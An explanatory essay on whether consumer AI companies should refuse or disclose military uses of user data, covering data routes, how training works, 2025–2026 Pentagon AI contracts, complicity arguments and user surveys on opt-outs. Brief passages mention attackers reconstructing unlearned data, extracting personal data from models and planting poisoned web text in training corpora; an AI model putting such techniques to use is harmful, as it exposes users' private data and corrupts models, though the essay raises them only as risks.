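# Should consumer AI developers disclose or refuse military uses of user data?

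## How user data can reach a military customer

Companies that offer chatbots, games and phone apps to the public collect data from their users. This user data includes what people submit, such as chats, photographs and scans, and what the service records about them, such as location and account details. Many of these companies train artificial intelligence (AI) models on it. Several now also sell models to armed forces, military intelligence agencies and their contractors. The best-documented of these customers is the US Department of Defense, or Pentagon, which the current administration calls the Department of War.

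The overlap has led to a dispute about what a consumer company owes its users. Some people want it to refuse military uses, some want it to disclose them and let users decide, and others would leave the limits to governments and the law. People tend to confuse what happens to a person's own data with what a military does with a model trained partly on that data. A company could sell such a model to an air force without sharing any chats. A court order could also make a company hand over a chat even if it sells nothing to any government.

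### Four routes from one phone

Dana, a hypothetical nurse in Ohio, asks a chatbot about back pain and has it draft a complaint to her landlord. She also plays a game that rewards players for filming nearby places, so she walks around a statue filming it. Her weather app logs her location. Some of this data could reach an armed force, or be useful to one, in four ways.

The simplest route is for a company to hand over the records, as a sale, a licence or a favour. The recipient then gets the material itself, such as Dana's chats or her film of the statue. If her account details are included, the recipient knows who she is. Removing them helps less than it used to, because people mention their employer and their street in chats, and software has become good at putting such hints together. According to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, AI agents have re-identified some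 of the participants in a set of redacted interviews. The company decides whether to hand the records over, within the limits of privacy law, its privacy policy and its terms of service (its contract with users).

A company can also keep the records, train a model on them and sell the model. Dana's chat stays on the company's servers. The customer gets a large file of numbers or, more often, access to it over a network, and normally nobody could find Dana in it. The company decides separately what to train on and whom to sell to, and years may pass between the two decisions. An account setting may give Dana some say over the training, but she has no say over the customers. Her film of the statue can reach a customer in the same way. The best-known dispute of this kind concerns scans by players of the game Pokémon Go and a navigation model for drones.

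A government can compel the company to disclose user data. The company then hands over Dana's records with her identity attached, because the demand concerns a particular account. Depending on the law, a judge or an official decides whether to issue the demand, and the company can comply, try to narrow it or contest it in court. Some US demands are secret, including those under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, so Dana may never hear of one. Police and intelligence agencies make such demands more often than armies do, but the categories overlap, since the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, is part of the Pentagon.

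The remaining route is through data brokers, firms that buy personal data from apps and other sources and resell it. Dana's weather app may pass her location to a broker under an advertising number for her phone, without her name, and a military agency can then buy it like any other customer. The data can soon identify her anyway, because it shows her phone at one address every night and at one hospital during her shifts. No judge reviews the purchase, because US agencies hold that the Supreme Court's warrant rule for location records applies when they compel a company to hand over data, not when they buy it. Just Security recounts a 2020 press report that U.S. Special Operations Command had bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads.

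Handovers, legal demands and broker sales all transfer facts about Dana, but selling a trained model transfers something else. Understanding what it transfers requires a rough idea of what training does.

### What training does to a conversation

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them. It takes the beginning of a text and computes a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Before training, the weights are random and the predictions are useless.

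Suppose the company includes Dana's complaint in its training text, and the program reaches the words "the boiler has been broken since". The word that really follows is "March", and the model gave it a probability of 0.02. The program scores the prediction with a quantity called the loss, the negative logarithm of that probability, which here comes to about 3.9. A certain and correct prediction would have a loss of zero. The program then works out for every weight which way a small change would lower the loss, and moves the weight slightly in that direction:

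new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope of the loss for that weight

The learning rate is a small number, perhaps 0.0001, so the probability of "March" in that place might rise from 0.02 to 0.0201. The program then repeats the step on the following words and documents, an enormous number of times.

The program adjusted billions of numbers slightly for Dana's letter, then adjusted the same numbers again for the next document. It didn't file the letter anywhere. If the company removed the letter and trained a new model from scratch, that model would behave in practically the same way. In that sense a model isn't a copy of its training data, and a buyer can't open it and read the letters inside.

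A trained model can contain some of its training data. If a passage occurs many times in the training text, or is unusual enough, the model may learn to reproduce it word for word. Researchers have got language models to output names, phone numbers and whole paragraphs memorised in this way. Developers remove duplicates and filter out personal details to make this rarer, but they can't rule it out. The risk is small for a single private letter.

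User data also leaves a more diffuse trace in a model, which no filter removes. A model can draft a complaint or make sense of a badly worded request partly because it has trained on very many letters and requests from people like Dana. Together these contributions are worth a lot of money, though any one person's is close to nothing. Outsiders can't easily judge how much of a given model's ability comes from chats. Web pages, books and code generally make up most of the text in early training, and chats matter more in the later tuning that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant.

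By contrast, a model that recognises a location from a camera image is useful because its weights retain what particular streets look like. Dana's statue may be recoverable from such a model when her letter to the landlord is not, although the customer would learn next to nothing about Dana from the statue.

### What the Pentagon buys from AI developers

The present arrangements began in July 2025, when the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). Most of what the public knows about the terms comes from more than 400 pages of contract papers that a news site obtained through a lawsuit. According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, the companies agreed to build prototypes for uses from logistics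 to intelligence and "warfighting". They also agreed to give the Pentagon access to their best models, brief officials on model performance and train staff. Data was to flow from the Pentagon to the companies, which could receive "benchmarks datasets for DoD use cases" and briefings on military missions. The Intercept's account does not mention user chats, but the government redacted a good deal of the papers, including descriptions of items it added to the contracts later.

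Google then amended its contract in April 2026 to cover classified work. Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) reports that the change included access through an API, an interface that lets a customer's own software send requests to a model. Model sales usually work this way, with the customer sending requests and receiving answers but no training data. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for "lawful operational use" of their technology on its classified networks. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. SpaceX is on the list because it now includes xAI, as Senator Warren's office's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) explains. Several of the eight matter here mainly as suppliers of chips, cloud computing or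 models for other businesses, and have no mass-market chatbot whose users might object.

Pentagon staff mostly use these products on GenAI.mil, an internal website for unclassified work. It opened in December 2025 with a government version of Google's Gemini. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that officials had also planned to add Anthropic's Claude, until a dispute over Anthropic's demand for contractual limits on surveillance of Americans and on autonomous weapons. ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government arrived on 31 August 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions* that GenAI.mil by then had 1.7 million users, up from the 1.3 million the Pentagon had announced in May, in a workforce of about 3 million.

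The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that its products endanger national security. In September an appeals court upheld the company's exclusion from military contracts, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic had been a supplier, and its model Claude was part of the Maven Smart System, which the data-analysis contractor Palantir supplies and the military uses to plan strikes. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said the move to other models was about 90% complete. A month later Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said it was finished. He said that Google, OpenAI and xAI supply models and that the Pentagon also uses open-weight ones, including Nvidia's Nemotron (Stan, 2026,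 *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Sankar is well placed to know, but he also sells a product whose main attraction is that customers can swap models.

| Developer | Service the public uses | What it has sold to the Pentagon | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT | Prototype contract, classified-network agreement, ChatGPT Mil | Current supplier |
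| Google | Gemini | Prototype contract, classified-network agreement, Gemini on GenAI.mil | Current supplier |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | Grok | Prototype contract, classified-network agreement, Grok for Government | Current supplier |
| Anthropic | Claude | Prototype contract, Claude within Maven | Excluded and replaced |
| Microsoft | Copilot | Classified-network agreement | Current supplier |

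The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download, so an army can take the model without asking. The developer can control who uses it only through the licence. People whose data went into the model have no chance to object to a later sale to the military, because the army doesn't need to buy it.

### Sales to other governments

European armed forces buy from some of the same companies. In September 2025 Google Cloud (2025) announced a £400 million contract to provide a cloud service to the UK Ministry of Defence, and in November Google Cloud (2025) announced a contract with NATO's communications agency for AI-capable computing cut off from the public internet. Marchandon (2026) reported that in January 2026 the French armed forces ministry awarded a framework agreement to Mistral, a French developer that also has a public chatbot. The agreement covers models,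 software and services, which the ministry will run on French infrastructure. It is a closer parallel to ChatGPT Mil than the Google contracts, which are mainly for infrastructure. By April the ministry and Mistral were also doing research on robotics and embedded systems, according to Mistral (2026). NATO has its own version of Maven, which passed its technical review in June 2026 and can run models from Mistral and Meta, according to the alliance. In March, OpenAI was considering a contract for NATO's unclassified networks, according to a news report on GDN Online.

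### How the military version differs from the public one

To a soldier, ChatGPT Mil looks much like the ChatGPT that Dana uses on the bus. The Department of War promised its staff "a familiar commercial experience", with chat, file uploads, projects and custom assistants. But OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) describes a custom version that runs on government-authorised cloud servers. Data that staff enter stays in the government environment, and OpenAI does not use it to train its public or commercial models. The product is cleared for sensitive unclassified material, which no one may paste into an ordinary account. OpenAI also said that its safeguards support "all lawful uses", which in military contracts means that the government may use a model for anything the law permits.

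The military version can also do less. One official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a private Claude subscription. The official said staff could not build agents on the government systems or connect GenAI.mil to their email.

The separation keeps a soldier's prompts out of the model that the public uses, but it does not affect what the military version was trained on earlier. OpenAI did not claim to have built that version without consumer chats. Consumer chatbots commonly train on conversations unless the user switches this off, so the soldier has a firmer promise about his text than Dana has by default about hers, and he may be using a model that her text helped to train.

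### Have chat logs themselves been sold?

No public evidence found so far shows a leading chatbot developer selling chat logs to a military. Contract documents from 2025 suggest that developers are selling models and expertise, but redactions leave the question open. If no such sales have happened, lack of demand is a poor explanation, because chats are full of information about people that an intelligence service would want.

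The closest thing to a counterexample is an accusation against DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. In June 2025 an unnamed senior US State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek was supporting China's military and sharing user information with Beijing's surveillance apparatus. The story, in the Taipei Times (2025), notes that Chinese law already requires companies to give the government data on request. Some months earlier, Fortune (2025) reported that the security firm Feroot had found code in DeepSeek's login process with links to the systems of China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company. One anonymous official from a rival government is weak evidence, and a link in login code doesn't establish what data was sent or who read it. Even if the official was right, the accusation was that DeepSeek shared user data with a surveillance apparatus, not that it sold the data to the military.

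For chatbots, then, the main issue is the sale of models trained partly on users' chats. Such a sale may not violate Dana's privacy in the usual sense, but the model could still be used to analyze her. Just Security warns that analysts could use the models now on classified networks to predict, from purchased records of Americans' movements and browsing, who is likely to join a protest. In that case, the chatbot company would have supplied the model used to analyze data about Dana from the weather app.

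## The case for refusing military uses

Privacy scholars, philosophers and campaigners have each supplied parts of the argument that a consumer company should refuse military uses. Assembled, it runs like this:

1. People gave the company their data for one purpose, such as getting help with a letter.
2. Military use is a different purpose, and it can gravely harm people who never dealt with the company.
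3. Nobody can easily take the data back out of a trained model.
4. Telling users afterwards therefore doesn't repair the wrong, and the company must decline.

The argument for refusing military uses is strongest when a company hands over users' chats, and it needs further support when the company sells only a model.

### What people gave the data for

Consumer privacy rules mostly depend on whether a company told people what it would do with their data and whether they agreed. Helen Nissenbaum of Cornell Tech proposed a different test, called contextual integrity, under which the sharing of information should follow the norms of the setting in which people gave it. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes those norms by five features: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the condition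 on which it is shared, such as consent, confidence or a warrant. A change in any of these can make sharing the information wrong, as when symptoms that a patient told a doctor in confidence are passed to an advertiser.

Dana sends her complaint about the landlord to a chatbot company in return for help with the draft. If the company passes it to a military intelligence agency, both the recipient and the condition for sharing it change, so Nissenbaum would presume a violation. She could overturn that presumption after weighing the interests of everyone affected, then political values such as free speech, then the purposes of the setting. Patients who fear where their records will go may lie to their doctors, and Dana might similarly stop mentioning her back pain to a chatbot. But Nissenbaum also accepts that doctors may sometimes report a contagious disease against a patient's wishes, and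 a government expecting an attack would make a similar argument.

Contextual integrity applies less well to the sale of a model. The army normally receives no information about Dana, so there is no flow for a norm to govern. Nissenbaum reports that a collaborator, Anupam Datta, has urged her to add use as a sixth feature, and that she is "increasingly persuaded". Without that addition, handing over chats violates contextual integrity, but the theory has little bearing on the sale of a model.

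In *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* (2024), the philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff and the legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier propose that developers be allowed to train, use and transfer a model only for the purposes for which they collected the training data. They imagine psychiatric patients who volunteer voice recordings for research. A hospital uses the recordings to train a model that detects depression from speech, and an insurer buys it to screen people who phone for a policy. The recordings never leave the hospital, and the model may contain no personal data, in which case EU data protection law doesn't restrict the sale. The patients have still helped build a tool for a use they never agreed to, and the people harmed are callers who gave no data.

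The complaint about chatbots is the same, with an army in place of the insurer. But the hospital had one purpose, while a chatbot developer can say that it collected chats to build a general assistant, which covers almost anything. Ruschemeier (2025), in *Generative AI and data protection*, thinks that a developer who opens a model to many outside customers will find it difficult, perhaps impossible, to keep to the original purpose. A strict rule against using data for new purposes would also stop the developer from selling to a bank or a school, which most users probably wouldn't mind. The case for refusing armies in particular therefore has to rest on the gravity of the harm as well as the difference of purpose.

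### Harm to people who never used the service

*Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) covers intelligence, surveillance and finding targets. Its main examples are Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, Israeli systems that relied on personal information and, it says, contributed to a large civilian death toll in Gaza. None of these is a foundation model, the general-purpose type of model behind chatbots. The paper treats them as a precedent for what error-prone predictions from personal data can do, at a time when contractors are offering foundation models for similar work. A June 2026 coalition statement, the Association for Progressive Communications' *Joint statement; AI-accelerated warfare must stop*, argues that using AI to find and strike targets speeds up assaults and creates new risks for accountability.

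This is good evidence that military AI can get civilians killed, but weaker evidence about chatbot models in particular. Claude did run inside Maven, the strike-planning system, but the Pentagon also buys chatbot models for logistics and office work, where the concern about civilian deaths is much weaker.

A user can waive her own objections to military use of her data, but she can't consent on behalf of a family living next door to a target. If the objection rests on harm to that family, even clear, early notice to users won't resolve it.

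### Why notice comes too late

Developers have tried to remove particular data from a trained model by adjusting its weights, a technique called unlearning. Khlaaf and colleagues point to research in which an attacker could use this adjustment to reconstruct the removed data. The reliable remedy is to retrain the model without the data, which is expensive. Switching off training protects a user's later chats but does not change existing models.

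Nissenbaum (2011) argues in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* that clearer privacy policies fail because they assume people can grasp every relevant fact when they agree. Someone who accepted a chatbot's terms in 2023 could not have weighed a contract that the company signed in 2025. Some developers had also published bans on military use that they later dropped.

The permanence of training is a weaker argument for refusing military uses than it first seems. Dana's letter barely changes a model, so most of what she can't withdraw couldn't be traced to her. Permanence matters more for passages that a model has memorised and for the combined contributions of millions of users.

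Late notice also doesn't establish that a company must refuse all military sales. The company could ask first, then train a new model for military customers using only the chats of people who said yes. The premises about purpose and permanence therefore support refusing to sell existing models, but only the premise about third parties rules out selling a new model trained this way.

### Responsibility for a small contribution

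*Complicity and Conditions of Agency* (Pauer-Studer, 2018) sets out Christopher Kutz's influential view of complicity, which holds people accountable for wrongs in which they intentionally take part, "independently of the actual difference I make". Kutz imagines Miriam, a researcher with pacifist leanings in a Defense Department-funded university lab, who works on a technology that will probably go into weapons. She says that she only works in the lab, much as a developer might say that it only supplies a tool and the army decides what to do with it. Kutz answers that Miriam's work makes sense only as part of the funder's project.

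Pauer-Studer thinks this leans too heavily on psychology, because some people deceive themselves without strain. She would ask whether people can coherently describe their work as harmless, given the aims and rules of the institution they serve. A developer would struggle with either test if it builds prototypes for "warfighting" and trains Pentagon staff under the contracts that The Intercept obtained. *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza* (2026) argues that engineers also have a personal responsibility to resist or blow the whistle if an army uses their company's algorithm to target civilians.

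Dana is in a different position from Miriam. Bazargan-Forward (2017), in *Complicity*, explains that lawyers disagree over whether an accomplice must want the crime to succeed or need only know that she is helping. Dana neither wanted a crime to succeed nor knew she was helping with one. Bazargan-Forward's own example is a villain who openly asks criminals for money to hire a hitman. Hundreds of them send small sums, which add up to far more than he needs. No single donation makes a difference, yet every donor seems liable for the murder. Bazargan-Forward argues that this is because each donor has authorised the villain to act for her. Dana has not authorised anyone to act for her.

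A user's moral position may change if she keeps chatting after learning that the company sells to the military. Lawson (2013) argues in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing* that knowing participation is enough for blame, even when it has no effect on the outcome. On that view, a company that discloses its military customers and keeps training on chats shifts some of the responsibility onto its users.

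The remaining objection is that one person's data makes no difference to a model. The philosopher Jonathan Glover answered a general version of it in 1975 with a story that Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) summarises. A hundred bandits raid a hundred villagers, who each have 100 beans for lunch, and every bandit takes one bean from every plate. No villager would notice one missing bean, but everyone goes hungry. Glover holds each bandit responsible for a hundredth of the total harm, which is equal to taking one villager's whole lunch.

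The same arithmetic assigns much less blame to each chatbot user. Suppose 100 million people's chats were used to train a model, and the chats' share in some wrongful strikes came to ten deaths. An equal split would make each user responsible for one ten-millionth of a death. The company can't divide its share this way, because it collected all the chats and makes one decision about all of them. Its responsibility depends on the difference between a model trained on everyone's chats and a model trained on no one's. Outsiders don't know how large that difference is, which weakens the charge against the company without removing it.

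### How much to refuse

A company that accepts the argument could refuse all defence customers, deny them only its user data and the models trained on it, or refuse only certain named uses.

None of the four developers that took Pentagon contracts in 2025 refuses all defence customers. Refusing them all comes most naturally to people who believe weapons research is always wrong. That position also faces the hardest objection, that defending a just cause is a duty. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes of the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies. If an invaded democracy asks for help, users' expectations about their chat logs seem a weak reason to refuse.

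One reply comes from the history of the AK-47 rifle. Philosophy Now's *No Consolation For Kalashnikov* grants that an inventor whose country faces destruction may be justified in designing a weapon, but argues that the design outlasts the war and escapes her control. The comparison fits open-weight models, which nobody can recall, but it fits poorly when the developer runs the model on its own servers and can withdraw it.

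A company that refused military use only of its user data and the models trained on it could still sell an army a model built from other material. Khlaaf and colleagues come closest to this position when they conclude that military AI and personal data may both have to be kept apart from commercial models, partly because enemies can extract personal data from those models and plant poisoned text on web pages that developers later use for training. Their objection also covers data that developers scrape from the web or buy from brokers, so excluding users' chats would only partly address it. They concede that models built solely for the military would still make mistakes and leak training data.

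This middle position follows most directly from the premises about purpose and permanence. The duty to defend a just cause is hardly an objection to it, because the army can still buy a model. The developer would need a separate training run, or perhaps only a separate round of later tuning if it didn't use chats in earlier training. No leading developer is known to have promised this.

Anthropic sells to the military but refuses two uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. According to Amodei's statement, the company was the first frontier developer on the government's classified networks, and Claude is used for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. Reuters reported that the Pentagon has since excluded Anthropic from military contracts, with an appeals court's approval. Amodei calls mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic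 values. He objects to autonomous weapons mainly because today's models aren't reliable enough, and he offered to work with the Pentagon on improving them. He doesn't mention how Claude's users expected their chats to be used. He also supports lawful foreign intelligence work, so the surveillance limit doesn't protect a user in Germany.

Turner takes a similar position in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*. As a researcher there, he opposed Google's Pentagon deal, and he argues that a developer can work with Western democracies without giving in to every demand. The just-cause objection largely doesn't apply to red lines of this kind. But Dana's letter would still be in the training data of a model that the army uses for every purpose the red lines allow.

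### If another supplier steps in

Refusal may change nothing if a rival makes the sale, as happened in 2026, when the Pentagon replaced Claude with other companies' models. Amodei had offered to help with a smooth transition. Other firms are unlikely to refuse. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) reports on interviews with people at commercial AI firms. Nearly all of them discussed ethics, but none called military use an absolute deal-breaker. One would probably refuse to build things "of a uniquely military capability".

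Christensen, in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, calls the defence that buyers could go to another seller the inconsequence argument. The British foreign secretary Philip Hammond used it after Hong Kong's police fired British-made tear gas at protesters in 2014, remarking that they could have bought it from the US. But an extra seller can lower prices, so that the buyer gets more for its money. Defense One's *‘If We Don’t Sell Them Arms, Someone Else Will’ Is a Myth* (2023) disputes other assumptions behind the argument in the arms trade. Those assumptions seem more plausible for AI models, since an air force can't quickly replace its fighter jets, while Palantir advertises how easily its customers can switch models.

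Christensen also has replies that don't depend on the market. He borrows a case from the philosopher Victor Tadros, in which a soldier is about to kill a villager and offers Jim some jellybeans to do it instead. The villager dies either way, but it still seems wrong for Jim to accept. Christensen admits that Jim intends the death, while an arms seller may only foresee it. But the seller does profit from the victims' lack of protection. His preferred reply is that the seller also tells the victims that they don't matter. In *Selling Weapons to Oppressive Regimes*, Christensen adds that a firm does this even by offering to sell, and since several firms can make offers at once, each offer is a further insult.

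He is writing about oppressive regimes, including states that are likely to turn weapons on their own people. The nearest equivalent among the Pentagon's possible uses is mass surveillance of Americans. It would be a stretch to apply the reply to a logistics assistant.

Glover accepts that an act that truly makes no difference isn't wrong, but warns that such acts are rarer than they look, because one person's choice can influence others, whose choices then influence more people. One developer's refusal could make it easier for the next to refuse. Turner's account offers a small test of this. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, but Google still signed its own deal.

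The argument that a competitor would do the work anyway is a better answer to the objection about civilians than to the objection about users. If a rival's model helps plan the same strike, Anthropic's refusal doesn't make the people under it any safer. But a company's obligations to its own users don't depend on what a competitor would do, just as a doctor who sells a patient's records can't excuse this by saying that the clinic across the road would have sold its own patients' records.

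## The case for disclosing them and letting users decide

If a company owes something to its users, it might meet that obligation by telling them the truth and letting them choose. On this view, a chatbot company may sell to an air force as long as it tells users so in terms they can act on. Some users might not mind. One might have a brother in the navy and be glad that he has good software. A company that refuses the sale for its users' sake is also deciding for them without asking.

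### Consent, choice and public knowledge

A patient's signature authorises an operation only if the surgeon has explained it and she was free to refuse. Similarly, if a chatbot user accepts the terms but nobody tells her that the company trains on chats and sells the resulting models to armed forces, her acceptance doesn't cover the sale. Telling her would fix this, as long as she can still refuse. The argument is stronger for selling models than for sharing the chats themselves. Giving a chat to an intelligence agency exposes the user personally, so the company would need her active agreement beforehand, since she might miss a notice.

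Disclosure also lets customers reward or punish a company. Claude reached the top of the App Store around the time Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and OpenAI accepted a deal. According to *Pathways to AGI* (2026), this suggests that Anthropic's principles may fit its market better than critics had assumed. A download chart measures a burst of new interest, and these users presumably learned of the dispute from the news, since no app had notified them. Still, some users evidently act on information about military deals when they have it.

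People have an interest in how their government arms itself, whether or not they use chatbots. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) describes a "triple black box". The legal scholar Ashley Deeks had warned of a double black box, in which secretive national security agencies use opaque AI, and Toh and Ayoub add the secrecy of private vendors. Public procurement databases leave out classified contracts and give few details about the others. Toh and Ayoub accept that some information is too sensitive to publish, but they want the Pentagon to release unclassified summaries of how it uses AI, whether it has tested the systems and what contractors do. A company that named its defence customers would supply a small part of this information. But a citizen who has never used a chatbot has as good a claim to it as Dana, and would use it to vote or complain to a representative rather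 than to change a setting.

The campaign group Privacy International argues in *What does it mean when Big Tech goes to war?* that investors, customers and people everywhere "deserve to know" how tech companies sell and deploy their technology, partly because the public's money and data help to build it.

### Four kinds of disclosure

A company can name every military customer without telling users whether their chats helped train what those customers bought, so it helps to consider each kind of disclosure separately.

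| What the company discloses | Model sentence | Who does this in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| That it has defence customers | "We sell our models to the US Department of Defense and to contractors that supply it." | OpenAI, Google and xAI, and Anthropic before its exclusion, mostly in announcements |
| That it trained a given model on user data and sells it to them | "We trained this model partly on our users' chats, and we sell a version of it to the US Department of Defense." | No leading developer, as far as outsiders can tell |
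| The contract terms | "The Department may use the model for any lawful purpose, with these exceptions, and here is the full contract." | OpenAI, for selected clauses |
| The government demands it received | "From January to June we received 40 government demands for user data and handed over data in 25 cases." | Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, in transparency reports |

Transparency reports are the most established disclosure practice, but they count demands for data from particular accounts, so a company could publish a thorough one without revealing that it sells its models to militaries.

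OpenAI named its customer and gave its reasons in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). It published some contract language there on 28 February and added more on 2 March, after critics raised the prospect of domestic surveillance. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) relayed a report that the two sides hadn't yet formally signed the revision. Users may miss such disclosures, since someone drafting a letter to her landlord has little reason to look at a company's news page.

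No leading developer states the link between chats and military sales. Dana could compare a company's training policy with its Pentagon announcement, but she still wouldn't know whether the military version descends from a model trained on chats. The nearest legal duty is in California's AB 2013. According to Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026*, developers must post an overview of their training data, including whether it contains personal information and when they collected it. They don't have to disclose who buys the model. The law also exempts systems that a developer builds for military or defence purposes and offers only to a federal entity, according to an analysis of the bill for the California Senate Judiciary Committee. ChatGPT Mil may well be exempt, in which case Dana could look up what kind of data went into the public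 version but not the military one.

### What a useful notice would contain

A hypothetical company that trains on chats and sells to the Pentagon might write this:

> We sell a version of this model to the US Department of Defense and to contractors that build software for it. They may use the model for any lawful purpose. So far they have told us that they mainly use it for paperwork, logistics and intelligence analysis. We trained the model partly on users' chats, but we do not give those chats to customers. If you switch training off today, we will leave your future chats out of our next models, unless you click thumbs up or thumbs down on an answer. We cannot remove what this model learned from your earlier chats. If you close your account, we will delete your stored chats within 30 days and earn nothing more from you, but the models we have already sold will not change.

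The first paragraph distinguishes the uses a contract allows from the customer's actual uses. The clause OpenAI published lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", subject to some limits. A company with such a contract would mislead people if it mentioned only logistics uses.

The notice should state the type of customer because people object to different buyers. OpenAI announced that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use its services, a detail that could change a user's mind. The notice should also cover contractors and resellers. Toh and Ayoub found that when the government buys technology through a reseller, the records don't consistently show who developed it. A user in Germany would want to know which country's forces are buying, since Privacy International complains that the companies' promises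 about surveillance mostly protect Americans.

The exception for thumbs up and thumbs down is based on real products. In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, Christakis (2026) found at least two providers where one click overrides the user's opt-out for the whole conversation without warning.

A company also has to decide when to show the notice. *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026) studies privacy tools inside the chat window. These tools suit a decision about one message, such as whether to paste in a phone number. A military contract isn't tied to any one message, so better times to show the notice are when a user sees the training setting and when the company takes on a new type of customer.

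### Whether notices inform people

In *Hoovered up as a data point*, Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues (2025) surveyed 211 people in the UK who used a chatbot at least once a month. They recruited through a paid survey platform and left the word "privacy" out of the invitation to avoid attracting people who already worried about it. Only 23.7% had read a chatbot's privacy policy or terms of use. The true figure is probably lower, since people rarely underreport this kind of reading. Of the whole sample, 28.9% had known they could opt out of training, and 7.1% had done so.

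The researchers then showed everyone a mock settings screen and asked what opting out would do. Just over half (54%) correctly answered that the company would stop training on their data in future but the model would keep what it had already learned. Another 36% thought the company would also remove what the model had learned from them, and 10% thought it would keep training on their data. Almost half expected that deleting their chats or account would clear their data from the model at once or within a few days. A notice that mentions an opt-out without explaining that it doesn't undo past training would therefore leave many people with a false belief about what opting out does.

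A larger survey found even less awareness of the opt-out. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, screened 3,270 UK adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender and ethnicity. In mid-2024 they questioned 906 of them who used chatbots at least weekly. Of these, 76.5% weren't sure whether they could opt out, and 53.8% didn't know that companies could use their data to improve a model. A higher share of Malki's participants, 75.8%, had heard of training on chats, but Malki and colleagues described the practice before asking whether people had heard of it, which makes it easy to say yes.

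American users report much the same. *From Awareness to Practice* (Gumusel, Yan and Otenen, 2026) surveyed 267 of them, mostly young graduates recruited through social media and acquaintances. They rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), averaging 2.38 for reading the policy or terms and 2.30 for feeling well informed before using a chatbot.

None of the three surveys asked about the military. In Malki's, 73.9% of respondents were not at all or only slightly concerned about companies training on chats. That is poor evidence of consent to military use, because the scenario they rated was a company improving its own AI models, with no mention of who might buy them. Continued use is also poor evidence of consent, because the 300 US ChatGPT users in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) tended to doubt that their conversations would stay private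 and used ChatGPT anyway.

Disclosure can work even if most users never read the policies, because they can rely on the people who do. Clearer drafting would help those readers. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), a review of six developers' policies, found that all six train on chats, though some of the policies say only that they "may". Very few ChatGPT users will have read OpenAI's published promise that its system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance", but they can read Laperruque's analysis of it in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* (2026). Agencies that buy data in bulk regard the Americans in it as incidental. Laperruque gives the example of the military's purchase of location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If only 1% of them were American, the military would have acquired the movements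 of nearly a million Americans, arguably without intending to.

### Unknown uses and secret contracts

A company can't foresee its contracts when it collects chats. It could write a clause broad enough to cover any buyer, such as "we may provide our models to government customers", but Dana would learn almost nothing from it. It could instead notify users before each sale to a new type of customer and let them keep later chats out of training, but that would be too late for anyone who objects to having helped at all.

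Contract terms raise a different problem, because outsiders may have no way to check what a company publishes. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a document released by the Pentagon that referred to OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer confirmed it was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation within hours. OpenAI said the document was a draft and that the company had rejected the phrase. Neither side supplied the full final text, and the government had blacked out the corresponding passage in the version for classified networks. OpenAI may be right, but the public has to rely on statements from the company and the Pentagon.

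Classification is a weak excuse for not telling users that a model trained on their chats is sold to the Pentagon. A company can disclose this without revealing a mission, a target or a unit. The Pentagon has named its suppliers itself, and the developer knows what it trained on.

### Disclosure without an exit

If the notice is clear and Dana reads it, she can keep her later chats out of training or move to another chatbot. But the companies behind ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok have all sold to the Pentagon. The people who pushed Claude up the App Store chart were choosing a company that wanted to keep selling to the Pentagon, within limits. Those limits give a real choice to someone who objects to mass surveillance, but hardly any to a pacifist. Dana could also give up chatbots, unless her hospital expects her to use one.

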